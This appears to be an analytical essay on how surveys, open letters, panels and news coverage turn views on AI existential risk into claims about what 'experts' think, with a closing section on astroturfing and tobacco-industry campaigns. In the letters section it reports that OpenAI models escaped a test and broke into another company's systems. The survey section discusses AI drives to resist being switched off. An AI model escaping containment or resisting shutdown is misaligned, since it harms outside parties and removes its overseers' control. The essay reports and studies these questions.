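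In a discussion of the AI Impacts results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one critic suggested writing to a random sample of perhaps 4,000 researchers and paying $100 for each answer. The critic estimated that AI Impacts had spent about $138,000 on payments, enough for nearly 1,400 answers at the higher rate, or a 35% response rate. This survey would be smaller but probably less biased.

A self-selected audience can give a very different answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people attending an event at Harvard almost the same extinction question. Before the event began, their mean estimate was 50.5% and their median answer fell between 40% and 60%. The wording differed slightly and more than two years had passed, but much of the gap must come from who chose to attend.

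Publicity is another possible source of bias. AI Impacts did its 2023 fieldwork a few months after two famous open letters about AI risk, so its respondents had probably heard the community's warnings. However, the letters evidently did not create the worry, because the median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was already 5% in 2016, before the letters and ChatGPT. A 2019 survey that offered researchers the same range of outcomes found a median of 2%. The share who wanted safety research to have more priority did grow, from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. It isn't clear from the surveys whether researchers were responding to better AI or to more prominent warnings.

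### Who counts as an expert?

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out to Scientific American that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. People who study the harms of present systems were therefore less likely to be invited. Mitchell also suspected that junior researchers, who get less email, were more likely to reply, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes.

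The forecasting panel includes a broader range of experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277, of whom 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were research staff at policy think tanks. Fewer than half had a technical or industry background. This is a sensible mix for forecasting AI's effects on society, since a computer scientist has no special knowledge of how governments would react to a disaster. But most people who read "AI experts" in a headline will think of people who build AI.

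Policy specialists may not be most worried about extinction either. The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 experts for a 2026 report, and their leading concerns included job disruption, democratic backsliding and AI companies capturing their regulators.

Specialists in AI safety give higher estimates than AI researchers in general, but the difference is not always large. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes an earlier survey of people working in AI safety and governance, whose median was about 10%, with answers from 0.1% to 100%. That is twice the median among AI researchers in general, but changing a question's wording can produce a larger difference. The median at the 2026 summit was higher, at 25%, but it covered existential catastrophes from any cause.

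### Did the funders choose the question?

AI Impacts got its money from Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and other backers of effective altruism have also supported it. Some researchers suggested to Scientific American that this support had influenced the group's questions. Weiss-Blatt told the magazine that more and more people were reconsidering whether effective altruism should set the agenda for AI.

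Grace answered that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that her colleagues' views varied more than people think. She adds in the FAQ that funding for such work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please any one funder. Much of the survey's budget goes to paying respondents, to reduce bias.

This is a reasonable defence against a charge of rigging the answers. But funding can favour some questions over others without corrupting anyone, as it favoured some methods in Holman and Bruner's model.

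The same is true of the critics. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025) states that its survey was part of a publicly funded programme on responsible AI. O'Donovan's team asked about training data, open-source models and the power of technology companies, and its paper calls existential risks speculative. The paper cites Ahmed's study of the AI safety community and concludes that researchers see AI as "normal" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. Each team asked the questions that its own framing makes important. A survey could ask the same random sample both an open question about their worries and a question about the probability of catastrophe. It would cost little more than either of these surveys did, and would show how many people who put the risk of catastrophe at 5% also consider it their main worry.

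### Expecting powerful AI

Researchers who disagree about AI's danger are often disagreeing about how capable it will become. In the UCL survey, 51% of researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability in all areas, was inevitable, and 24% disagreed. About 5% of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Those who didn't think it inevitable were more likely to worry about hype (10%, compared with 2%).

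The forecasting panel's estimates follow the same pattern. Its median expert gives a 2% chance of a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI remains a capable assistant, and a 10% chance if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. So two experts could agree about how dangerous a given system would be and still give very different overall estimates because they expect different levels of AI progress.

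The panel's expectations of progress have been rising. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours by May. Such evidence gives researchers a reason to move towards the community's view of how fast AI will advance, but they can do so without adopting its view of what powerful AI would do.

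### Does knowledge produce concern?

Field asked participants how well they knew four ideas from the safety literature. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. 21% knew the term fairly well or well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with such terms.

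Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. This is plausible, since someone who learns why a machine might resist being switched off may become less confident that people could do it. Among participants familiar with scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

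But concern may also lead people to learn the vocabulary. People who can define transubstantiation are more likely than others to be Catholic, mainly because Catholics have more reason to learn the word. About 9% of the people in Field's sample who gave their profession were safety researchers, who need these terms for their work and were far more worried than the others. A handful of such people can produce a weak correlation by themselves. Field's correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was a weak −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

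People can also understand an idea without knowing the term for it. Most participants didn't know the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. The most concerned participants knew slightly less about machine learning, so a sceptic could use Field's reasoning to argue that concern comes from ignorance of how AI works.

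Field also ran a small experiment in which participants read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Those who read the warnings became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached this part of the study, about 22 for each text, and the reading took less than five minutes. The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and it is weak evidence of how months of study would affect people's concern.

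A better experiment would recruit several hundred researchers who know little about AI safety, and pay them enough that few refuse or drop out. The researchers would be randomly assigned to spend ten hours studying the main arguments for concern, the best criticisms of those arguments, or an unrelated topic in machine learning. Everyone would take a test of understanding and rate their concern before the course, just after it and a year later. If knowledge of the arguments produces concern, those who studied them should end up more worried than those who studied the unrelated topic. The experiment needs the critics' course because any one-sided course might persuade people. If each course moved its students towards its own side, that would be evidence of persuasion more than of learning.

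Researchers could follow new doctoral students for several years and record whether they became worried about AI risk before or after they learned the AI safety community's terms.

### Agreement by claim

AI researchers in general mostly support safety research, but they disagree widely about how large the risk is. They are almost evenly split on whether AI should advance faster or slower.

| Claim | What researchers answered | Extent of agreement |
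|---|---|---|
| Safety research should have more priority | 70% agree (Grace and colleagues) | Broad |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agree (Field) | Broad |
| AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks | 87% agree (O’Donovan and colleagues) | Broad |
| Outcomes as bad as extinction have at least a 5% chance | 58% say so (Grace and colleagues) | Split |
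| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% agree (Field) | Split |
| AGI is inevitable | 51% agree, 24% disagree (O’Donovan and colleagues) | Split |
| AI progress should be slower than it is | 35% prefer slower, 27% the current speed, 39% faster (Grace and colleagues) | Split |
| Existential risk is the greatest worry about AI | 3%, or at most 12% with related worries (O’Donovan and colleagues) | Mostly confined to the community |
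| The chance of existential catastrophe is around 25% | Median of 5% for catastrophe from AI (Grace and colleagues), against 25% from any cause among safety leaders | Mostly confined to the community |

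## How does one community's view come to be reported as what experts think?

On 30 July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a "chilling consensus" among America's "AI architects" that AI development might soon have to slow down. As evidence, it first cited an open letter signed by more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, rather than a survey of researchers. When AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2023, they split almost evenly over whether AI should advance faster or slower, though opinions may have shifted since.

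Before a view appears in print as what experts think, someone drafts it, others sign it, a reporter summarises it, and sometimes an official repeats it. Each can leave out something readers need to judge the view.

### Four letters

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised two of the best-known letters. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons, organised another. *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026), an article hostile to effective altruism, reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise "Pacing the Frontier", which employees of AI companies signed.

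| Letter | Organiser | Main claim or request | Range of signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | AI researchers, heads of AI companies, scholars from other fields |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | AI researchers, clergy, politicians, celebrities, the general public |
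| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | AI company employees, with two nonprofits | The US government should support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development | Employees of AI companies only |
| MisAnthropic Statement, November 2026 | Center for AI Safety | Anthropic is not a safe AI company | AI safety researchers, their critics, business rivals of Anthropic, mathematicians, writers |

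The 2023 statement is one sentence long and gives no probability, date or policy, so Ana and Ben could both sign it despite their very different estimates of the risk. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, announced it in *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) under the headline "Top AI Scientists Warn". The New York Times story about the same 350 or so signatories was headlined *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). Both labels fit part of the list, but readers may well trust scientists and executives to different degrees. The Center did mention that Meta's leaders had not signed, which is more than most organisers reveal about who is missing.

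The 2025 statement demanded much more, and very few people at the leading AI companies signed it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists six current employees of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and five of Google DeepMind. Nine months later, 1,095 people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day.

The difference in wording must explain much of this. Signers of the 2026 letter were asking for preparations, not yet for a slowdown. But other things had changed too. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic's chief executive signed the letter and OpenAI endorsed it, so employees of those companies had little to fear from signing.

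### Why broad wording works

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) admired how the letter's drafters had attracted so many signatures. The drafters asked for groundwork instead of immediate action, chose the word "pacing" over "pause" or "shutdown", and did not spell out the threat to human survival. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the phrase "address emerging risks" could refer either to models that already misbehave or to future machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but thought this was right, because the word "stop" would have lost the letter many signatures.

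When a statement contains a phrase with two meanings, people who agree with either one can sign it, and the number of signatures doesn't show how many agree with each. This can happen without dishonesty, since every signer can sincerely accept the statement as she reads it.

Some signers of "Pacing the Frontier" also left public comments, which show how much they disagreed. A copy of the list from the first day, saved in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signers and 70 comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive, and Luke Bennett of Anthropic thought there was nothing to lose by it. Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that a careless attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, and Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its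 lead.

Some people sign letters that they mostly disagree with. Two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, emailed 143 early signers of the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. *Why They're Worried* (2023) describes the views of the 37 who replied. Almost none had much hope of a pause, and most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signer hadn't read it all. Many had signed to get the attention of companies, regulators or the public. They all agreed that AI companies were moving too fast, a much weaker claim than the letter's. Signers with reservations may have been more likely to reply, so disagreement could be less common among signers as a whole.

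### How many people did not sign?

Mowshowitz quotes an estimate by the researcher Andrew Trask that the first day's signers made up 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, or about 4% of the three combined. Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn, so the percentages are approximate.

The other 96% did not necessarily disagree. Some had probably not heard of the letter on its first day, and others may have feared for their jobs, although 267 people signed anonymously. The number of signers had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). Not all of them were specialists. The list includes several chief scientists, but also a recruiter and an account executive, who work for AI companies but are probably not "AI architects".

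A better measure would be the share of people who signed out of those the organisers asked. The Future of Life Institute personally approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry before it published the 2023 pause letter. If it had published the number who refused, readers could have learned something about opinion in the field.

For some signers' purposes, it matters less how many people refused to sign. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed to help create common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. Someone who would slow down only if her rivals did too has to know that they are willing, and that they know she is. A public list of names achieves this better than an anonymous poll. But a reporter can't use the list as a poll, because it doesn't show how many people refused to sign.

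### When opponents sign together

*The MisAnthropic Statement* of November 2026 accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, pointed out that the statement's supporters "disagree on almost everything" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). Its signatories include Soares, Émile Torres and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Thomas Dietterich, who had declined to answer the AI Impacts survey, also signed.

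People from opposing camps are unlikely to have copied one another, so their agreement is stronger evidence than the same number of signatures from one circle. But they may not be agreeing on the same thing. Soares thinks nobody can safely build a superintelligence. Verdon presumably opposes Anthropic for other reasons, such as a dislike of one company gaining so much power. Both can call Anthropic unsafe, but their agreement wouldn't meet Miller's calibration condition. Some signers also run or helped found companies that compete with Anthropic, so they stand to gain if it loses customers.

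The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) introduces a statement with the words "Experts agree". The signers included eminent computer scientists, but also several of the institute's leaders, a novelist and a former prime minister of Nepal. A reader who sees only the word "experts" can't tell how many of the signers know about AI.

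Reporters could also have misunderstood who was behind the statement. The Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had "joined" the coalition. Six days later, its newsletter *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described the statement as "led by" the Center and put the number of signers at more than 1,000. The contact addresses on the statement's website belong to the Center, so anyone who checked could have found the organiser.

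### From the letter to the headline

Organisers sometimes overstate a letter before reporters see it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reposts the release for the October 2025 statement. In it, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that "experts want to ban" superintelligence. In the same release, Stuart Russell, one of the most prominent experts to sign, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

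Tegmark also claimed that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The institute's poll had found that 5% supported the current unregulated development, and 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree it is safe. The other 95% includes everyone who wants only some regulation.

The Future of Life Institute did not limit its *Statement on Superintelligence* to experts. The statement counts "experts and public figures" among its supporters, and more than 70,000 people have signed it. The Daily Beast used the words "Experts warn" in a picture caption above a story about royals, politicians and television personalities who had signed alongside two famous AI scientists.

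Reporters described the letter "Pacing the Frontier" with varying accuracy. Nolan (2026) correctly explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers wanted tools for slowing AI development "if it ever becomes necessary". But Wang, who was criticising the letter, described it as a call for the government to slow development. Exaggerating what the letter asked for suited its opponents as well as anyone who wanted a dramatic headline.

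Reporters can also count the same people twice. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Fortune (2026) put his warning in context by citing the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the letter "Pacing the Frontier" and a risk estimate from his colleague Evan Hubinger. Coxon and Hubinger had both signed the letter, so only the survey was clearly a separate source, and Fortune used the 2022 results although newer ones were available. The article suggested that concern was "ramping up", but signing the letter did not involve giving a probability, so the letter can't show that estimates had risen since the survey.

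### Who is available to quote?

A reporter with a few hours to write a story can't survey a field, so she rings well-known people who answer quickly and have something quotable to say. Press officers and letters with famous names make this easier. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reviews earlier research on this habit, including a study of thirty years of American and British coverage. That study's main finding was that the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space. It also found that journalists favoured experts from industry over academics.

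Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were the two most cited computer scientists when the Center for AI Safety published its 2023 statement. Both signed it, and both signed the 2025 statement. A reader who saw "AI pioneers warn" in both years may have counted two separate warnings, though the best-known names were the same. Hinton and Bengio are no less credible for repeating their view, but the repetition isn't new evidence.

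*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) examined opinion articles about AI in Swedish newspapers. Computer science was the most common discipline among the academic authors, but none of the computer scientists wrote an article about long-term risk. Those articles came mostly from people in mathematics, economics or philosophy. Their warnings could still have been right, since the argument depends partly on philosophy and economics. But a headline that called these writers "AI experts" would have misled readers about their training.

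The choice of experts can also produce the opposite headline. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, October 2025) reported that three of five experts answered no to the question in its title. Even if 70% of all experts would answer yes, a random sample of five would contain a majority for no about 16% of the time. An editor's selection is not random, so the result is even weaker evidence of what the field thinks.

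A single source's background can matter as well. Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor who has long wanted reporters to explain the ideologies of the AI figures they quote, complained about the Wall Street Journal's profile of Coxon. Goertzel reports that Coxon came from the AI safety community. A reader who doesn't know this might assume that his experiences at Anthropic first alarmed him, and treat his resignation as a new and independent warning.

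One answer to complaints of this kind is that a profile describes one person and makes no claim about experts in general. Another is that Coxon's earlier beliefs have no bearing on events he witnessed at Anthropic, which other employees can confirm or deny. These answers are good for his testimony about the company but weaker for his predictions about AI, because readers need to know whether he already held those views when he joined.

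### Who pays for reporters and advisers?

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays early-career reporters to work in established newsrooms and gives grants for AI stories. It also publishes Transformer. Its funders include Coefficient Giving. In response to suspicion about this money, Tarbell says that funders have no say over its journalism and that editors at the host newsrooms control what its fellows publish.

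That protects individual stories from interference, but it doesn't remove every effect of the money. A newsroom with an extra AI reporter will probably run more AI stories, and a reporter who met safety researchers during her training may call them first. Anyone could test this by comparing the people Tarbell fellows quote with the people other AI reporters at the same outlets quote. If the lists were similar, there would be much less reason for suspicion.

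Government offices also rely on outside money for expertise. Politico's 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. Three senators who led work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have policy interests.

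Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no particular policy goals, didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and didn't direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman added that it had played no active part in selecting, training or placing fellows. However, Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". In the same document, Open Philanthropy welcomed ideological diversity and did not require any particular worldview. The document therefore weakens Zwetsloot's reply but doesn't show that Horizon rejected people who disagreed.

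The senators' offices replied that the senators made their own decisions, and one said its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology. Zwetsloot said he would prefer the government to employ enough specialists of its own to make such fellowships unnecessary. The programme has continued and pays ordinary fellows a salary of $130,000, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Past fellows have worked at the Departments of Commerce and State and at several think tanks.

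A Senate hearing in September 2023 shows how news coverage of expert opinion could miss a shared funder even when no one hides their views. Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation and Dewey Murdick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology both testified about long-term AI risks. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others underscored "the fright that exists in my soul". A journalist could truthfully have reported that experts from two respected institutions had alarmed a senator. But Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year and supplied almost all of the Georgetown centre's funding. Both institutions replied that funders did not influence their conclusions. Even if that is true, the two institutions shared a major funder.

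Politico's own reporting shows how easily critics' views can also be presented as what experts think. The article states that "many AI experts" disputed Open Philanthropy's view of who would bear the cost of AI licensing. It supports this with a quotation from one of them, the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, and it earlier quotes another, Deborah Raji, making a similar point.

### How a panel differs from a letter

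Unlike people who sign a letter, members of a panel can change the text. Bengio chairs the most prominent panel on AI risk, which produces the International AI Safety Report. Governments commissioned the report at a summit in Britain in 2023. For the first full edition, published in January 2025, 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated members of an advisory panel. Bengio led a separate group of writers, and other senior researchers gave advice. In all, 96 experts contributed and had final control over the text.

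The contributors included some of the community's best-known critics. Raji and Sayash Kapoor were among the writers, and Arvind Narayanan and Dietterich were senior advisers. The report summarises evidence but does not recommend policies, so its contributors didn't need to agree on whether to slow AI down.

The text could record disagreements about the evidence. On the danger of people losing control of AI, the 2025 edition reported that some experts consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. That passage can't be read as a consensus on the size of the risk, but it leaves out how many experts hold each view. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses a scale on which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. The AI report used no such scale, so two readers could understand its "likely" quite differently.

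Sceptics can object to the report's chair, staff and remit. Bengio had already signed the 2023 extinction statement and later signed the 2025 call for a prohibition, so he was hardly a neutral chair. Britain's AI Security Institute, which exists to study such dangers, provided the supporting staff. Governments also asked for a report on AI safety, so even a balanced panel would spend most of its time on risks. Including critics makes it harder for one camp to misstate the evidence, but it does not change what the panel was asked to study.

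### What should readers be told?

A reader can judge the word "experts" only if the report tells her:

- what the people are experts in, and how many of them work on the question;
- the exact claim they accepted, along with any important disagreement among them;
- who organised and paid for the letter, panel or testimony;
- how many people the organisers asked, and how many declined;
- whether any of the people quoted separately also appear in a letter or survey that the story cites.

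Reporters will often be unable to find the number who declined, but they can tell readers that it is unknown. Most of the rest would have fitted into a short description of "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day:

*About 1,100 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, roughly 4% of their staff, have asked the US government to help prepare ways of slowing AI development. Half of them work for Anthropic, whose chief executive also signed. They disagree about whether AI is already advancing too fast. Two nonprofits helped to organise the letter, and it isn't known how many people declined to sign.*

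## How does a shared view differ from media strategy and astroturfing?

Two nonprofits helped to organise the letter "Pacing the Frontier". That doesn't settle whether it was astroturfing, because nearly every public campaign has organisers. It is more useful to ask whether the speakers believe the message, whether they coordinate, and whether they hide who organises or pays.

| Case | Do they believe it? | Do they coordinate? | Do they hide the organiser or payer? | Name |
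|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues repeat a view they picked up from one another | Yes | Not necessarily | No | Community echo |
| An association's press officer places its members' articles | Yes | Yes | No | Media strategy |
| An actor praises a product on television | Perhaps not | Yes | No | Advertising |
| A company secretly funds a "citizens' group" of real supporters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Astroturfing |
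| Government agents pose as ordinary voters | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes | Astroturfing |

Only concealment separates the last two rows from the others. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar line, treating a group's authenticity as separate from how well it plans and how much harm it does. One of its examples is a prank from June 2020, when teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve seats at a Donald Trump rally and leave them empty. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against such a campaign, because the teenagers used no fake accounts and did not mislead Facebook's users. They did mislead the rally's organisers, so a coordinated campaign can deceive someone without being astroturfing.

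Hiding a name also differs from hiding a sponsor. Protesters in the Arab Spring concealed their identities online to escape surveillance. Readers of "Pacing the Frontier" still knew that its anonymous signers worked for AI companies.

### Sincere people with a sponsor

The sociologist Edward Walker, in *Grassroots for Hire*, studied consulting firms that recruit members of the public to campaign for paying clients. He told Henry Farrell, who interviewed him about the book, that nearly 40% of the Fortune 500 appear on the firms' client lists. The firms prompt people to write to politicians, stage apparently chance meetings with legislators, and sometimes set up front groups. Walker calls a campaign astroturfing if it does any of the following:

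- pays people heavily to take part;
- claims mass support without disclosing that it has only one sponsor or a few;
- uses forgery, fraud or misrepresentation.

Working Families for Wal-Mart, created around 2005, met the second test because it hid the fact that Wal-Mart was its only funder.

Payment is a harder test to apply, because someone paid to attend a protest may fully agree with its message. Onlookers are misled if they assume she cared enough to come unpaid. If the organisers disclose the payment, onlookers can take it into account, so payment misleads mainly when someone conceals it.

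A sponsor can also mobilise people who have their own reasons to care. Walker thinks this works better than inventing supporters, if the consultants name the client. Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, recruited local branches of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to show that opposition to a tax reform was broader than people expected. The members may well have opposed the reform sincerely. But *The Industry Behind TurboTax's Astroturfing* (Walker, 2014) uses Intuit's campaign to illustrate how deceptive tactics backfire when journalists or advocacy groups expose them. Unexposed campaigns are harder to count, so hidden sponsorship may succeed more often than the known cases suggest.

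Even when a campaign discloses its sponsor, the number of supporters shows only that the sponsor could find that many people who agreed. Walker found that consultants approach the people most likely to say yes, who are usually committed partisans with a history of political activity.

Undisclosed help with the press is harder to classify, but it begins to resemble astroturfing when it changes how many people readers think are speaking independently. Suppose an engineer writes an article about the dam, and an association's press officer improves the opening and finds a newspaper to print it. The engineer still believes what he wrote, and few readers would feel cheated. Now suppose the same officer places six such articles in one week, and each engineer claims that his own worries led him to write. Readers would think that six people had come forward unprompted.

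### A secret service on Twitter

Researchers rarely know for certain which accounts belong to a hidden campaign. *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2019) starts from a list of accounts published by a South Korean court. Before the presidential election of December 2012, agents of the National Intelligence Service posed on Twitter as ordinary citizens who favoured the conservative candidate, Park Geun-hye. Less than ten days before the vote, an opposition politician found one of the agents in an office used for the covert campaign. The agent locked herself in for more than 40 hours and deleted over 180 files, but prosecutors recovered emails that listed accounts, passwords and the agents in charge.

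Keller and colleagues found 702 of the listed accounts in a 10% sample of Twitter traffic, and compared them with other Korean-language users. The agents had left several traces:

- **Copied text.** The accounts posted about 100,000 original tweets, and some 45,000 of these appeared on more than one of the agents' accounts. More than half the time, the copies went out in the same second, because agents used software that posts from several accounts at once.
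- **Simultaneous sharing.** Hundreds of accounts repeatedly passed on the same message within a minute of one another.
- **Office hours.** The agents tweeted mostly during the working day and much less at weekends, when ordinary users were busiest.
- **Sudden silence.** Their activity collapsed after the discovery on 11 December, just as other people were tweeting more about the election.

Keller and colleagues attribute these traces to the agents' working conditions. Agents had to report how many tweets they had sent and how many followers they had gained. Their chief could easily check those numbers, but judging whether each account resembled a real person would have taken far more effort. Copying and pasting was therefore the easiest way to meet the target. Language models now make it easy to give every account its own wording, so copied text is probably a less reliable sign than it was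 in 2012.

The researchers then used the same traces to find 834 more suspect accounts. Fewer than 10% of these were still active years later, compared with 40% of ordinary accounts, which supports the suspicion that the agency ran them. The campaign seems to have had little influence. Known and suspected accounts together produced only about 1% of the original tweets in the sample, and about 40% of retweets of the known accounts came from inside the campaign.

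Keller and colleagues classify astroturfing as disinformation even when all the posts are true, because the accounts mislead the audience about who is speaking. An agent who sincerely preferred Park and posted only accurate news about her would still have been astroturfing.

### Why an honest community can look like a campaign

Software can find groups that act together, but it is much worse at telling which of them are deceiving anyone, according to *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025). For example, in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) trained a program to distinguish ten state-backed campaigns from four legitimate groups: members of the US Congress, British MPs, academic and professional security researchers, and a random set of users. The program was almost perfect at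 recognising new activity by campaigns it had already seen. On unfamiliar groups, its best version caught 88% of the campaigns, but about 40% of its alarms were false, rising to more than 70% when campaigns made up a smaller share of the examples.

Vargas and colleagues examined the ten days on which the program most often mistook a legitimate group for a campaign. On three of those days, the group was reacting to a single event. Members of Congress were responding to the 2019 State of the Union address and to the president's declaration of a national emergency, and MPs were marking Remembrance Sunday. The researchers found no such event on the other seven days, so shared reactions explain only some of the errors.

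Protesters can coordinate more closely than political parties do. In *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media*, Hristakieva, Cresci and colleagues (2021) studied Twitter during Britain's 2019 general election, measuring coordination by how often two accounts retweeted the same messages. A group of about a hundred people campaigning against a retrospective tax, the "loan charge", was among the most tightly coordinated but shared the least propaganda. The researchers concluded that its members were genuine activists. A low propaganda score can't rule out a hidden sponsor, but it shows that a group can coordinate closely without spreading manipulative content.

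Schoch, Keller and colleagues are more optimistic about detection in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (2022). They object that members of Congress and MPs are a poor comparison, since staff often run their accounts. Their method looks for accounts that post or share identical messages within a minute of each other. On average, it found 74% of the accounts in each of the larger campaigns that Twitter had exposed, though Twitter may have used similar methods to find those campaigns, which would inflate that figure. In a German campaign that encouraged vaccination, real people posted under a shared hashtag, and they looked no more coordinated than random users.

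The two results are compatible because the researchers counted different behaviour. Schoch and colleagues found that retweets produce the most false alarms, and Vargas and colleagues' program relied heavily on retweets. People who follow the same accounts often share the same article, but they seldom keep writing the same original sentence in the same minute unless someone has given it to them. Even that can be innocent, as when a charity openly offers supporters a text to paste.

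A method with a low error rate can also produce mostly false accusations when campaign accounts are rare. In one American case, Schoch and colleagues' method caught just over 80% of the campaign's accounts and wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary ones. At those rates, if ten of the 10,000 accounts discussing a subject belonged to a hidden campaign, the method would flag about eight of them, along with about 100 ordinary accounts.

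If a researcher leaves an AI company and hundreds of forum readers share the news within an hour, we should expect a burst of similar posts. The claims of coordination made in September 2026 therefore need evidence of a hidden organiser, not just of matching posts.

### Doubt from real scientists

Astroturfers can use real people. *Conspiring to Fight Science* recounts that the heads of the main American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 because newspapers had begun to report that smoking caused cancer. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the public relations man John W. Hill persuaded them that funding science was better than shunning it. The companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and hired a prominent geneticist, C. C. Little. In 1954 the committee sent a pamphlet that stressed favourable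 research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers.

The committee's name disclosed who paid for it, so at first the companies hid less than Wal-Mart did. But they concealed its purpose and who chose its projects. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) used internal documents to show that company lawyers helped select research, contrary to what the industry told the public. Philip Morris later went further. *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship* describes its plan for regional teams of "independent" experts on passive smoking, overseen by a coordinating scientist and American lawyers. Another company, Brown & Williamson, had stated the aim as "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 document.

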